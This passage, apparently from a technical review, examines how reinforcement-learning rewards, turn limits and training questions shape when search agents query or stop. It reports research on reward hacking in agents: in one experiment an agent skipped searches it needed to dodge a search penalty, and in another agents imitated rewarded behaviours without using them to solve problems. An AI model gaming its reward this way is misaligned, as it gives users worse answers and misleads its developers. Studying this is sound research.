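Both tests compare two answers from the same model without checking either against the correct answer, so a search step counts as over-search even if the model gives the same wrong answer with and without it. A single match also does not show that the model could have relied on its memory, because the answer it gave without searching may have been a lucky guess.

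### Rewarding confident searches

Wu and colleagues suspected that both errors came from agents' poor estimates of their own knowledge. They sampled five answers per question from each of four 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 models and measured an agent's confidence by the lowest probability it had assigned to any token in its search queries. Across the four models and four datasets, the more confident answers were more accurate in ten of the sixteen comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. The largest gap was on Bamboogle, a dataset of only 125 questions, where the more confident answers were 12.5% accurate and the less confident ones 6.3%.

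Their remedy, β-GRPO, makes confidence a condition of the reward. After the agent has produced a trajectory $T$, the training software finds the lowest token probability in any of its queries:

$$C(T) = \min_{t,\; w \in q_t} P(w)$$

Here $q_t$ is the query at step $t$, $w$ is a token in it and $P(w)$ is the probability that the agent assigned to that token. The reward is then

$$R(T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right and } C(T) > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

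GRPO computes advantages from these rewards as usual. Wu and colleagues set the threshold $\beta$ to 0.4. If a trajectory has no searches, the confidence condition does not apply, and a correct answer from memory gets a reward of 1.

For example, an agent makes two queries whose least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then answers correctly. $C(T)$ is 0.3, so the reward is 0. If the agent had answered correctly after the first query, it would have earned 1. Another query can lower $C(T)$ but never raise it, so the rule somewhat discourages extra searches without counting them. But the measure is crude, because an unusual name or an awkward phrase can make a token improbable even when the agent is right to search.

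A model trained from scratch with this reward did not learn to search effectively. The researchers therefore started from a trained 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and trained it with the reward for 200 more steps. For comparison, they trained the same starting model for 200 steps with the ordinary answer reward.

| | Ordinary reward | β-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average exact match on seven benchmarks (%) | 30.9 | 34.4 |
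| Over-search rate (%) | 21.1 | 19.9 |
| Under-search rate (%) | 42.0 | 34.7 |

Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave averages of 34.1% and 33.6%, so the gain did not depend on the exact threshold. But most of the improvement in search behaviour came from less under-searching, and the agent still made nearly as many unnecessary searches as before.

### Why a fixed penalty overcorrects

An obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every search. Let $c$ be this penalty, $k$ the number of searches a question needs, $p_{\text{search}}$ the chance of being right after making them, and $p_{\text{guess}}$ the chance of being right without any. Searching earns more than guessing only if

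$$p_{\text{search}} - ck > p_{\text{guess}}$$

The table below applies a penalty of 0.15 to two invented questions. On both, the agent is right 20% of the time if it guesses and 60% of the time if it searches.

| | Searches needed | Expected reward for guessing | Expected reward for searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop question | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 |
| Three-hop question | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 |

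On the three-hop question, guessing now earns a higher reward than searching, even though searching would triple the chance of a correct answer. The penalty is largest for the questions that need the most research.

A penalty of 0.05 would fix this example, because searching on the three-hop question would then have an expected reward of 0.45, which is higher than the reward for guessing. Early in training, however, the agent might be right only 30% of the time after searching. Its expected reward for searching would then be 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, which is lower than the reward for guessing, so the same penalty can stop the agent from ever learning to search.

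GRPO can worsen the problem if the search penalty also applies to wrong answers. Suppose that four attempts at a hard question all fail, after zero, one, two and three searches. Without a penalty, their rewards would tie and the model would learn nothing from them. With a penalty of $c$ per search, the rewards are 0, $-c$, $-2c$ and $-3c$, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. As with the penalty for wrong answers in *EchoSpec*, the size of $c$ does not affect the advantages, so even a tiny penalty would push the agent strongly away from searching on questions it cannot yet answer.

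*SAAS* reports a preliminary experiment with a fixed search penalty. Search calls fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of outcome-only training, and training collapsed at around step 250. The agent avoided the penalty by skipping searches it needed, which the paper describes as reward hacking (raising the reward in a way the designers did not intend). A smaller penalty might have done less damage, but under-searching is the failure that the reward arithmetic predicts.

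A more selective reward can overcorrect too. *HiPRAG* tests each step separately and adds a bonus to correct, well-formatted trajectories in proportion to the share of steps that involve neither over-search nor under-search. Its researchers also trained versions whose bonus depended on only one of the two errors. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter model, where an answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer:

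| Error that the bonus targets | Accuracy (%) | Over-search (%) | Under-search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Over-search only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Under-search only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Targeting over-search alone made the agent skip more of the searches it needed, and accuracy fell slightly. Targeting under-search alone produced most of the gain in accuracy but raised over-search by half a percentage point. For this model, missing searches led to wrong answers, while unnecessary ones mainly made the agent less efficient.

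### A penalty that follows what the model knows

The method in *SAAS* penalizes only searches that the current model appears not to need. For each training question, the model makes eight attempts, four with the search tool and four without it. The results determine how the reward treats searching:

- **No search needed:** at least two of the four attempts without the tool are right, and every search costs 0.05.
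- **Search needed:** all the attempts without the tool fail and at least one with it succeeds. Each search costs 0.05, but only beyond the number in the shortest successful attempt.
- **Unclear:** in all other cases, searching costs nothing.

The software repeats this classification with the current model during training, so a question can move from the second group to the first when the model learns its answer.

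The main part of the reward is token F1, and the search penalty applies only if the answer is completely right. With a limit of five searches, the penalty is at most 0.25, so a completely right answer earns at least 0.75. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the agent does not learn to avoid searching from groups in which every attempt fails.

Training also has two stages. The first uses the answer reward alone until performance on validation questions stops improving, and the second adds the penalty. When the researchers applied the penalty from the start, the 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. When they classified the questions only once, using the untrained model, accuracy was 42.8%. Both results support the claim that a penalty must account for what the agent can currently do.

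The next table compares the full method with ordinary GRPO, averaged over seven benchmarks. A language model judged whether the answers were right.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, *SAAS* (%) | Searches, GRPO | Searches, *SAAS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 45.8 | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 52.8 | 2.21 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 48.7 | 2.94 | 0.97 |

The clearest evidence of over-search comes from single-hop questions. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter agent went from 2.26 searches per question to 0.56 with no loss of accuracy (73.9% before, 74.0% after), so most of the searches it dropped had been unnecessary.

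On multi-hop questions, however, the same agent lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, so some of the searches it dropped on those datasets had been useful. These losses are hard to see in the average because it includes three single-hop benchmarks on which accuracy hardly changed.

The way the method defines a surplus search may be partly responsible. Suppose all four attempts with the tool are right, after one, two, two and three searches, and the shortest succeeded through a lucky guess. The method still counts the other attempts' extra searches as surplus, so the rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. GRPO converts these into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which strongly reinforces the lucky attempt and strongly discourages the most thorough one, even though its answer was also right.

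*AutoSearch* identifies unnecessary searches within a single trajectory. During training, the agent writes a provisional answer after every search, and the first correct one shows when it could have stopped. Each search after that point reduces the reward by 0.1. If no provisional answer is correct, each search adds 0.025 to the reward, which encourages the agent to keep searching on hard questions. The resulting 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 48.0% exact match with 1.27 searches per question on six benchmarks, compared with 46.8% and 2.36 for Search-R1. Other parts of the reward may account for the gain in accuracy, but the agent clearly did not need Search-R1's extra searches to match its accuracy. A correct provisional answer can also be a guess, so this method shares some of the same weakness.

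### Small agents that fail to finish

The study of small agents by Jayadas and colleagues seems at first to be more evidence of over-search. They trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model separately with three rewards, using three random seeds for each. The rewards were exact match, token F1, and a version of token F1 that gave 0.1 instead of 0 to a well-formatted answer with no correct words.

| | Exact match | F1 | F1 with format reward |
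|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ended without a usable answer (%) | 22.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Searches per attempt at the start of the longest runs | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Searches per attempt at the end of the longest runs | 6.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The first row covers four multi-hop benchmarks and all three seeds. The other two come from the training logs of a single seed.

All three agents began with about 6.5 searches per attempt. Exact match mostly failed to reduce that number, but it did not teach the agents to search more. The agents trained on F1, which is also an outcome reward, roughly halved their searching, so the failure to reduce searching in this study came from all-or-nothing scoring.

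Jayadas and colleagues propose an explanation based on the limit of 8,192 tokens. An attempt that reaches the limit has no answer and receives no reward. Under F1, finishing usually brings some reward, because even an imperfect answer may share a few words with the reference. With the format reward, any well-formed answer receives some reward. Under exact match, a wrong answer and an unfinished attempt both score 0, so an agent that is rarely right has little incentive to finish. The training logs fit this account, but the researchers did not vary the limit to test it.

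For all three rewards, accuracy was highest in attempts with two searches and lower in attempts with more. Jayadas and colleagues warn against concluding from this that extra searching makes answers worse. The steep drop at the highest search counts comes from attempts that the software cut off, which score zero whatever the agent had found. The gentler decline between two and four searches may only mean that harder questions require more searching. Comparing only the finished attempts doesn't solve the problem, because each reward left a different share of attempts unfinished.

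Among finished attempts with two searches, the agents trained on exact match were the most accurate, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the format reward. In seven of the nine training runs, accuracy tended to be higher at the checkpoints where the agent searched more. Shorter trajectories saved computation, but there is no sign that searching less improved the answers. An agent that runs out of turns may still lack the evidence it needs, in which case its searches failed but were not unnecessary.

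### Needless searches and early answers in one agent

An agent can search too much and still stop too early, because the two errors tend to occur at different steps. On an easy step, a search is quick, uses few resources and is almost certain to succeed, so training gives the agent no reason to skip it. On a hard step, further searches often fail or use up the remaining turns, and a guess may earn just as much reward.

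In an invented example, a user asks for the birthplace of the person who kept the Harrow Point lighthouse in the year Queen Victoria died. The agent can recall without searching that Victoria died in 1901, but it looks up the date anyway. It then searches for the lighthouse and finds that the keeper in 1901 was Thomas Aldane. Nothing it has read gives Aldane's birthplace, but it answers with the name of the town nearest the lighthouse.

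Given what the agent already knew, the question required two searches, one for the keeper and one for his birthplace. The agent made the right number of searches, but one was unnecessary and it skipped one it needed. A penalty on searches might remove the lookup of Victoria's death, but it would also make the agent less likely to look up Aldane.

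## The view that training questions and turn limits decide how long agents search

Search-R1 agents usually run two or three searches per question. ASearcher, an agent that Gao and colleagues released in August 2025, made more than 100 tool calls in some training attempts. Both projects rewarded only the final answer, so much of the difference must come from something else. Gao and colleagues argue that an agent cannot learn long searches if its training questions never require them or its turn limit never allows them.

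### How one reward can teach different habits

The training questions, the search tool and the turn limit affect the three numbers in the stopping inequality, $p_{\text{now}} > f \, p_{\text{later}}$, so changing these conditions can reverse what an agent learns even if the reward stays the same.

In an invented example, a question has six hops, and the agent has a 90% chance of finding each fact once it has the previous one. Its chance of completing the chain is $0.9^6$, or about 53%, while a guess from memory is right 10% of the time. With a limit of 32 turns, searching is rewarded much more often than guessing, so training encourages it. But an agent limited to three searches cannot reach the sixth fact and can be right only by guessing. Training then reinforces the lucky guesses and discourages every other attempt, including those in which all three searches succeeded.

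Easy training questions also keep an agent from learning to search for longer. On a two-hop question, an agent that has read both relevant passages gains nothing from a third search. If all the training questions are like this, long trajectories rarely receive more reward than short ones, and the agent gets little practice at recovering when a query fails late in a search.

Even with hard questions and a generous limit, the agent has to attempt a long search before training can reinforce it. Suppose that, at each decision on the six-hop question, the agent searches again with probability 0.5 and otherwise answers. Only $(0.5 \times 0.9)^6$, or 0.8%, of its attempts complete the chain, and only 6.5% of groups of eight attempts include a success. If it searches again with probability 0.9, 28% of attempts and 93% of groups succeed. The model's initial tendency to keep searching therefore also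 affects whether it can learn to search for longer.

### ASearcher and the 128-turn limit

To illustrate the consequences of Search-R1's low turn limit, Gao and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent a question from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require tools. The agent had to identify a species, a 2021 article and papers by two researchers, then work out which animal the sources shared. It put several unknowns into one query and drew conclusions that its search results did not support. An agent based on QwQ-32B, which had no training in search, made many more tool calls and found the right articles, but missed the key details in them. Although this is only one question, it shows that an agent allowed to search for longer also needs the skill to use the results.

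Developers have a practical reason to keep turn limits low. In ordinary training, the software generates a batch of trajectories and waits for the slowest to finish before updating the model. The longest ASearcher trajectories contained about 100 times as many tokens as the short ones, so most of the hardware would have stood idle. Gao and colleagues made training asynchronous, so that each trajectory runs independently and the software updates the model as soon as enough trajectories have finished. A long trajectory continues during the update, so successive versions of the model may generate different parts of it. This made it practical to allow 128 turns for an agent based on QwQ-32B and 32 turns for smaller agents.

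They also selected harder questions. They started with 304,000 existing multi-hop questions, trained a model on them, and had it attempt each one 16 times. They kept about 16,000 after discarding any question the model never got right, got right at least half the time, or could answer with at most one search turn.

A second agent wrote new questions by modifying simple ones. One seed question asked when Michael P. Hein was born. The agent replaced his name with facts about him, a step that Gao and colleagues call injection, so the question asked about a county executive who had let the Catskill Mountain Railroad keep running. It then made the details vaguer, which they call fuzzing, and changed the railroad's name to "a historic mountain railway". They removed questions that QwQ-32B could answer without tools and kept 25,624.

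The QwQ-32B agent was trained in two stages. The first used questions of mixed difficulty, and the second kept only those that took at least five tool calls. In both stages, a language model judged the final answer, and the agent got no reward for searching itself. By training step 200, the agent typically made around 40 tool calls in its longest attempts. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 43.7% before training to 52.8% after the first stage and 58.7% after the second. On xBench-DeepSearch, a benchmark of difficult web searches, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 42.1% and then 51.1%.

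The second stage changed the questions but not the reward, and accuracy rose, as this view predicts. But the additional training could also explain the gain, since Gao and colleagues did not train a comparison agent on the original mixture for the same length of time.

Two other results from Gao and colleagues suggest that the turn limit matters less than their paper's title implies. The agents with 7 and 14 billion parameters could use 32 turns, but their searches rose only to about six per question. That is more than Search-R1 makes but far below the limit, so something else kept the number low. Gao and colleagues also forced the trained QwQ-32B agent to use its tools for a minimum number of turns, and accuracy rose as they raised the minimum. They take this as proof that complex tasks need long trajectories. It also means that, without a minimum, the agent was still stopping when more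 searching would have helped, despite hard training questions and a limit of 128 turns.

### Ten turns from a smaller model

In December 2025, Wu, Xu and colleagues at Tencent reported a cheaper version of the same approach. They trained Qwen3-8B to make ten or more retrieval turns reliably, using ASearcher's synthetic questions and fixed document collections instead of the live web. They say that standard datasets of one- and two-hop questions, such as HotpotQA, do not produce this behaviour, and that GRPO can produce it without first fine-tuning the model on examples.

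Harder questions appear to have been necessary for their agent but not sufficient. The team also used a second language model to summarize the retrieved documents, which stabilized training and made longer searches possible. They had to handle abnormal trajectories and make sure that training used exactly the tokens the agent had generated, and they call stability mostly an engineering problem.

Not all of ASearcher's questions were hard. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model answer a sample of 800 with search tools. It made 5.4 tool calls on average, but the median was 1. Questions answered in so few calls seem unlikely to teach an agent to search ten times.

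One reason is that o3 knows much more than an 8-billion-parameter model, which may need several searches for a fact that o3 can recall. Another is that, as the agent improves, all its attempts at the easy questions succeed and earn the same reward, so more of the training signal comes from the minority of hard questions. The number of searches a question requires therefore depends on the model, and developers have to measure it with the one they intend to train.

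### Questions with shortcuts

A question can also be much easier than it looks. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question with four clues to a year in the mid-twentieth century, including a refugee convention, a martial arts contest and the first regular colour programming on an American television network. The intended solution combines all four clues, but the agent searched for the television clue alone, and its first results pointed to the right answer, 1951.

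They analyse such cases by asking which sets of clues are enough to identify the answer. Let $I$ be the collection of all such sets, and let $Q(P)$ be the smallest number of retrieval calls that can verify the clues in set $P$. The least searching that the question demands is then

$$Q^* = \min_{P \in I} Q(P)$$

$Q^*$ is the minimum over all sufficient sets, including those the question writer never considered. If one query can verify one sufficient set, $Q^*$ is 1, no matter how many other clues the question contains. For any set $P$, $Q(P)$ is at least the number of retrievals needed to collect the evidence if the agent could run any query from the start. It is also at least the length of the longest chain in which each query needs a name returned by an earlier one.

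Deng and colleagues identify four kinds of shortcut:

- **One page covers several clues.** The agent can then verify them with a single retrieval.
- **One clue is too distinctive.** It identifies the answer, or nearly does, as the television clue did.
- **The question contains searchable text.** A question about a Canadian union leader repeated his remark that people "want to work, not protest". The agent searched for the phrase and found his name, Jack Munro.
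- **The model already knows the answer.** One agent proposed Cleopatra before running any search, then put her name in a query.

#### Naming the answer before finding it

To detect the last kind, they define an answer-before-evidence indicator, which equals 1 if the model names the correct answer before that answer appears in any retrieved text, and 0 otherwise. Three annotators checked 200 trajectories without knowing how the indicator had classified them. They confirmed the behaviour in 89.0% of the flagged trajectories and found it in 3.0% of the others. If the indicator flags 10% of a dataset, these rates imply that the behaviour actually occurs in about 11.6%, so the indicator is accurate enough for comparing datasets.

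This rate does not measure premature termination, though, because an agent that names an answer from memory may go on to verify it properly. Deng and colleagues also calculate the rate only from successful trajectories, so it excludes agents that recall a wrong answer and stop there.

The indicator is most useful alongside the number of searches. On questions from the OpenSeeker dataset, a strong agent averaged 50.2 retrieval calls in its successful attempts, but the correct answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds (a round may include several calls). In 20.0% of attempts, the agent named the answer before retrieving it. So although the number of calls suggests that the questions are demanding, much of the later searching was checking or detours. A model that learns from such trajectories gets many examples of long searches, but fewer in which the long search led to the answer.

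#### Removing the shortcuts

The FORT method builds each question from a network of linked facts and is designed to block the shortcuts at every step. It starts from an obscure subject, preferably one without an English Wikipedia page, and collects facts about it from different kinds of sources. It favours facts that reveal little on their own, and it derives new ones that no single page is likely to state, such as that two artists performed at the same venue. It then leaves out intermediate names and blurs exact values, so that 1863 might become "the second half of the nineteenth century".

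A strong search agent then attempts the draft. If it succeeds in fewer than 30 retrieval calls, the software revises the question once. One draft mentioned an aircraft that the Soviet Union had shot down, which revealed the year of a film. The revision attributed the incident to "a certain country during the Cold War". If the agent fails, the software may make vague clues more specific. Among the shortcut-prone drafts that the agent could still solve after revision, the average number of calls rose from 28.7 to 55.6.

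To test whether this produces better training data, Deng and colleagues made four training sets of 3,000 trajectories each. They kept the teacher model, search environment, student model and training procedure the same. Three sets came from existing public datasets and differed in how many retrieval calls their trajectories contained. The fourth used FORT questions and matched the number of retrieval calls in the longest of the three.

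| Source of questions | Average retrieval calls | Round in which the answer first appears | Answer named before evidence (%) | BrowseComp accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 55.7 |
| Public datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 13.4 | 59.7 |
| Public datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 16.1 | 60.7 |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 9.2 | 63.9 |

Longer trajectories helped, and questions with fewer shortcuts helped further at the same length. The gain from reducing shortcuts was 3.2 points on a single run of BrowseComp, so part of it may be chance. But in a separate test, removing all the shortcut controls from the FORT method also lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter student, from 61.9% to 54.9%.

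Among the public datasets, the share of trajectories that named the answer early nearly doubled as accuracy rose, so answering from memory does not seem to be the main problem. Accuracy is more closely related to the round in which the answer first appears, which suggests that students benefit most from examples in which the agent has to work for a long time before the answer appears.

The students learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example trajectories, so no reward was involved. The experiment therefore shows that questions affect what an agent learns, but not that an outcome reward would work well with better questions. It also mainly measures accuracy on BrowseComp, not whether the agents stopped at the right time, and models can answer some BrowseComp questions without search tools.

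### Habits from before reinforcement learning

Another possibility is that the agent's starting habits matter more than anything that happens during reinforcement learning. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, tested this by keeping the outcome reward fixed and changing the model that entered training. They first had language models compare successful and failed trajectories on 500 questions. Four behaviours distinguished the successful ones:

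- **Information verification:** checking findings against several sources and citing evidence in the reasoning.
- **Authority evaluation:** noticing conflicts between sources and giving more weight to the reliable ones.
- **Adaptive search:** changing the search strategy in response to earlier results.
- **Error recovery:** recognizing a mistake and correcting it.

They then fine-tuned small models on trajectories from Gemini 2.5 Flash that displayed all four, a step they call behaviour priming, and trained them with GRPO and an outcome reward. For comparison, they trained unprimed models with the same reward, as well as models that had learned from trajectories chosen only for their correct answers. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, where WebWalkerQA is a benchmark of answers that lie several links deep in websites:

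| Examples used before reinforcement learning | Average steps per example | WebWalkerQA, before (%) | WebWalkerQA, after (%) | GAIA, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.3 | 26.1 | 11.7 |
| Correct answers | 3.9 | 24.3 | 36.8 | 17.5 |
| All four behaviours | 6.8 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 21.4 |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | 7.6 | 15.3 | 35.5 | 27.2 |

The bottom row is the most surprising. Priming the model with examples that all ended in wrong answers did not improve its performance on WebWalkerQA, but after reinforcement learning it did far better than the unprimed model. It had apparently learned ways of searching that became useful once the reward helped it reach right answers.

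The evidence for these four behaviours in particular is weaker. On WebWalkerQA, the primed model was only 0.4 points ahead of the one that had learned from correct answers. The gap on GAIA was larger, but it amounts to four of the test's 103 questions.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, may be part of the explanation. Higher entropy makes a model's attempts at a question more varied. The unprimed model's entropy collapsed early in reinforcement learning, and its accuracy soon levelled off. The primed model started with higher entropy and kept more of it, and its accuracy rose more slowly but reached a higher level. This fits the six-hop example, in which a model that seldom tries a long search produces few long searches that the reward can reinforce.

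In one of its failures, the unprimed model answered prematurely after using only four of the 25 steps the tests allowed, so the limit did not cause it to stop. The model had to find how many patients had enrolled in a clinical trial. It searched, tried to summarize the results, repeated the same query and answered 100 without checking the trial's official record. The correct number was 90.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong also found evidence against the outcome reward. During reinforcement learning, the share of the unprimed model's trajectories with error recovery fell from 39.7% to 11.2%, and the share with authority evaluation fell from 18.1% to 9.8%. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for each behaviour raised error recovery to 86.5%, but accuracy on GAIA was 7.8%, compared with 16.3% for the outcome reward alone. The size of that loss is uncertain because the paper's main results give 11.7% for the outcome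 reward alone. The researchers suspect that the model learned to imitate the behaviours without using them to solve the problem.

#### The cost of learning from examples

Fine-tuning can also teach an agent to search too much. Wu, Xu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning gives a model a better starting point for long searches but tends to lock it into one pattern, so it runs many searches even on simple questions.

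Zhang and colleagues showed that the length of a model's searches closely follows the length of its training examples. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B on trajectories with fewer than ten tool calls and another on trajectories with ten or more. On BrowseComp, the first averaged 8.8 calls and the second 37.1. The second was more accurate, at 7.1% against 2.8%, but it filled its context window in 80% of attempts, against 5% for the first. The researchers recommend including a few short trajectories among the long ones. Neither copy had gone through reinforcement learning, so this kind of over-search can arise without an outcome reward.

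### Comparisons that keep the reward fixed

ASearcher and Search-R1 differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify a cause. ASearcher's largest agent had a different base model, harder questions, a higher turn limit and a web browser, and a language model, rather than exact match, judged its answers. The Tencent agent combined new questions with document summaries and changes to the training software.

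*InfoAgent* provides a more controlled comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of their 14-billion-parameter agent on the same questions with the same outcome reward, but changed either how the model was prepared or which search tool it trained with. The tool was either their own web search tool or the simpler Wikipedia retriever from Search-R1. All the versions in the table used the web tool when tested on BrowseComp.

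| Fine-tuned first? | Search tool in training | Tool calls per question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Web | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| Yes | Wikipedia | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Yes | Web | 33.5 | 10.0 |

The number of tool calls varied more than threefold under the same reward. The search tool made a large difference. Because the questions came from Wikipedia, the simpler retriever had access to the necessary facts, but it was worse at finding them, which lowers $p_{\text{later}}$ and makes further searching less worthwhile.

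Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is indispensable, while the Tencent team considers it optional. Their results may differ less than their conclusions, since the *InfoAgent* model made 9.7 calls per question without fine-tuning, close to the ten turns the Tencent team aimed for. With that many calls, it reached only 3.0% accuracy on BrowseComp.

None of these studies trained otherwise identical agents with different turn limits, so the claim about limits has the least direct support. Yang and colleagues raised Search-R1's turn limit and found almost no difference, but they did so after training, when the agent had already learned to stop early. Training questions and turn limits also cannot explain every case of under-searching, because the *MultiAgent-OPD* system stopped searching partway through a single training run.

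## Whether trained agents answer before the evidence is sufficient

To tell whether an agent stopped searching too early, researchers have to check what it had retrieved by the time it answered. Counting searches is not enough, because an agent may find the answer on its second search or still be guessing after forty. SeekBench, a benchmark released in September 2025 and later published as *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, scores this evidence turn by turn. Its main result counts against the view that outcome rewards teach agents to stop too early, although it omits some of the cases most relevant to that view.

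### Scoring the evidence

For each search, a judge reads the query and its results and decides whether the results contain enough information to answer the query and whether they are clear. Results are unclear if they are vague or mention several things the query could mean, such as two films with the same title. The evidence state $E$ is the number of these two criteria that the results meet (0, 1 or 2).

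Under SeekBench's ideal rule, an agent answers if $E$ is 2 and never otherwise. Let $\pi^*(k)$ be 1 when $k = 2$ and 0 when $k$ is 0 or 1. The calibration error of trajectory $i$ is then

$$CE_i = \sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E_{i,t}=k)\,\bigl|P(\text{answer}_{i,t}=1 \mid E_{i,t}=k) - \pi^*(k)\bigr|$$

Here $t$ is the turn. Within one trajectory, $P(E_{i,t}=k)$ is the share of turns spent in state $k$, and the conditional probability is the share of those turns on which the agent answered. A model's calibration error is the average over its trajectories, and 0 is perfect.

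For a single trajectory, the formula reduces to the share of turns on which the agent broke the ideal rule. Suppose an agent passes through states 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 and answers on the fifth turn. It should have answered on the fourth, so it broke the rule on one turn in five, and its error is 0.2. An agent that answers on its third turn, after states 0, 1 and 1, has an error of 0.33. If it instead answered on its tenth turn, still without reaching state 2, its error would be only 0.1.

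An unsupported answer therefore counts as one wrong turn, while a long unnecessary search counts as many wrong turns. Two simpler rates from SeekBench are more useful for studying premature termination. The overconfident rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent answered although its evidence never reached state 2. The overcautious rate is the share in which the evidence reached state 2 but the agent gave no answer.

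The evaluation covers 28,493 trajectories, with 283,950 steps, on seven question-answering datasets. Experts annotated only 190 trajectories, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the full set. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.73 between the model and the experts and 0.81 among the experts. Both figures are averages over several kinds of annotation, so the model may be more or less reliable at judging the evidence state.

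### Fewer unsupported answers after training

The comparison includes an untrained Qwen2.5-7B model, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning.

| | Answered without ever reaching good evidence (%) | Reached good evidence but gave no answer (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1 | 3.0 | 0.329 |
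| Untrained, with examples | 51.1 | 2.4 | 0.317 |
| Trained agents together | 35.3 | 8.5 | 0.309 |
| ASearcher | 34.3 | 4.4 | 0.302 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1 | 4.8 | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 4.7 | 0.305 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 0.319 |

All four trained agents gave fewer unsupported answers than the untrained model. Search-R1, the agent that critics of outcome rewards most often study, gave the fewest. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, but only 8.4% of the time without it. Some of that gap must come from the questions, since an obscure question makes both good evidence and a right answer less likely.

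Like training, examples in the prompt helped, removing 12 of the 28 percentage points without making the model withhold more answers.

The rise in missing answers, from 3.0% to 8.5%, comes mostly from Search-R1. SeekBench describes that agent as extremely conservative, but some of its attempts may have ended without an answer because they ran out of turns. The original Search-R1 recipe allows only four actions, and SeekBench's definition does not separate agents that decline to answer from agents that the software cuts off. If many of Search-R1's attempts were cut off, its low rate of unsupported answers is less impressive, because an attempt with no answer cannot contain an unsupported one.

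Calibration error barely improved, probably because it gives heavy weight to unnecessary turns. Search-R1 did slightly worse on this measure than the untrained model with examples.

### Better searching or better stopping

An agent can give fewer unsupported answers without learning anything about when to stop. Let $h$ be the share of trajectories that never reach good evidence, and $a$ the share of those in which the agent answers anyway. The rate in the table is $h \times a$. In an invented example, an untrained model fails to find good evidence in 65% of trajectories and answers in 97% of those, which gives 63%. After training, it fails in 37% and answers in 95% of those, which gives 35%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from better searching, and the agent still answers almost as often as before when it lacks good evidence.

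SeekBench does not report $h$ and $a$ separately, but it found that the trained agents were less likely than the untrained model to answer on any given turn, whatever their evidence state. This suggests they had become slower to answer in general, even when they had good evidence.

The timing of answers also suggests that having good evidence has little effect on when trained agents answer. One plot shows how soon agents answered, with separate curves for trajectories that had reached good evidence and those that had not. If agents waited for good evidence, the curve for trajectories that had reached it would rise earlier. The two curves were close together for the untrained model and only slightly further apart for the trained agents.

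An agent that pays little attention to its evidence can also keep searching after it has found the answer. A ReSearch agent was asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5, and it retrieved a page stating that Jack Dee had won. It then reasoned that it still had to find the winner and kept searching before it answered "Jack Dee".

Another experiment suggests that more than half of Search-R1's advantage over the untrained model comes from writing better answers rather than from better searching. The researchers gave one agent's complete trajectories to another agent, which wrote a new answer without searching. When Search-R1 answered from the untrained model's trajectories, F1 rose from 33.5% to about 37.0%, compared with 39.3% when it used its own searches. Search-R1 may have drawn on its memory as well as on the retrieved text.

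These results are compatible with the loss of abstention in *EchoSpec*, since an agent can find evidence more often and still be less likely to abstain when there is none.

### What the evidence score leaves out

SeekBench excludes every question that an agent answered correctly without searching in any of three attempts, because such questions don't test how agents use evidence. But these are also the questions on which an outcome reward favours answering from memory. SeekBench also excludes questions on which agents earned full credit for a speculative answer while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer. An example is "Who developed the CPU?", to which an agent might reply "John von Neumann".

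The benchmark therefore cannot show whether training made agents more likely to take a shortcut that works. It can still show whether they take the shortcut on questions where it fails, and a general habit of answering early would probably have appeared there. *AdaSearch* found that Search-R1 searched even when it could have answered from memory, so the excluded questions may not matter much for that agent.

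A more serious limitation, which affects multi-hop questions, is that the judge receives the agent's query and its results but not the user's question. In the earlier Veldmoor Observatory example, one agent stopped after one hop without looking up where the architect was born. If its query was "Who designed the Veldmoor Observatory?", the result was clear and sufficient for that query, so $E$ was 2. SeekBench would then count the agent's wrong answer as one given with good evidence.

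The opposite error is also possible, because an agent might combine several partial results into a well-supported answer without any single search reaching state 2. The true rate of premature termination could therefore be higher or lower than 35.3%.

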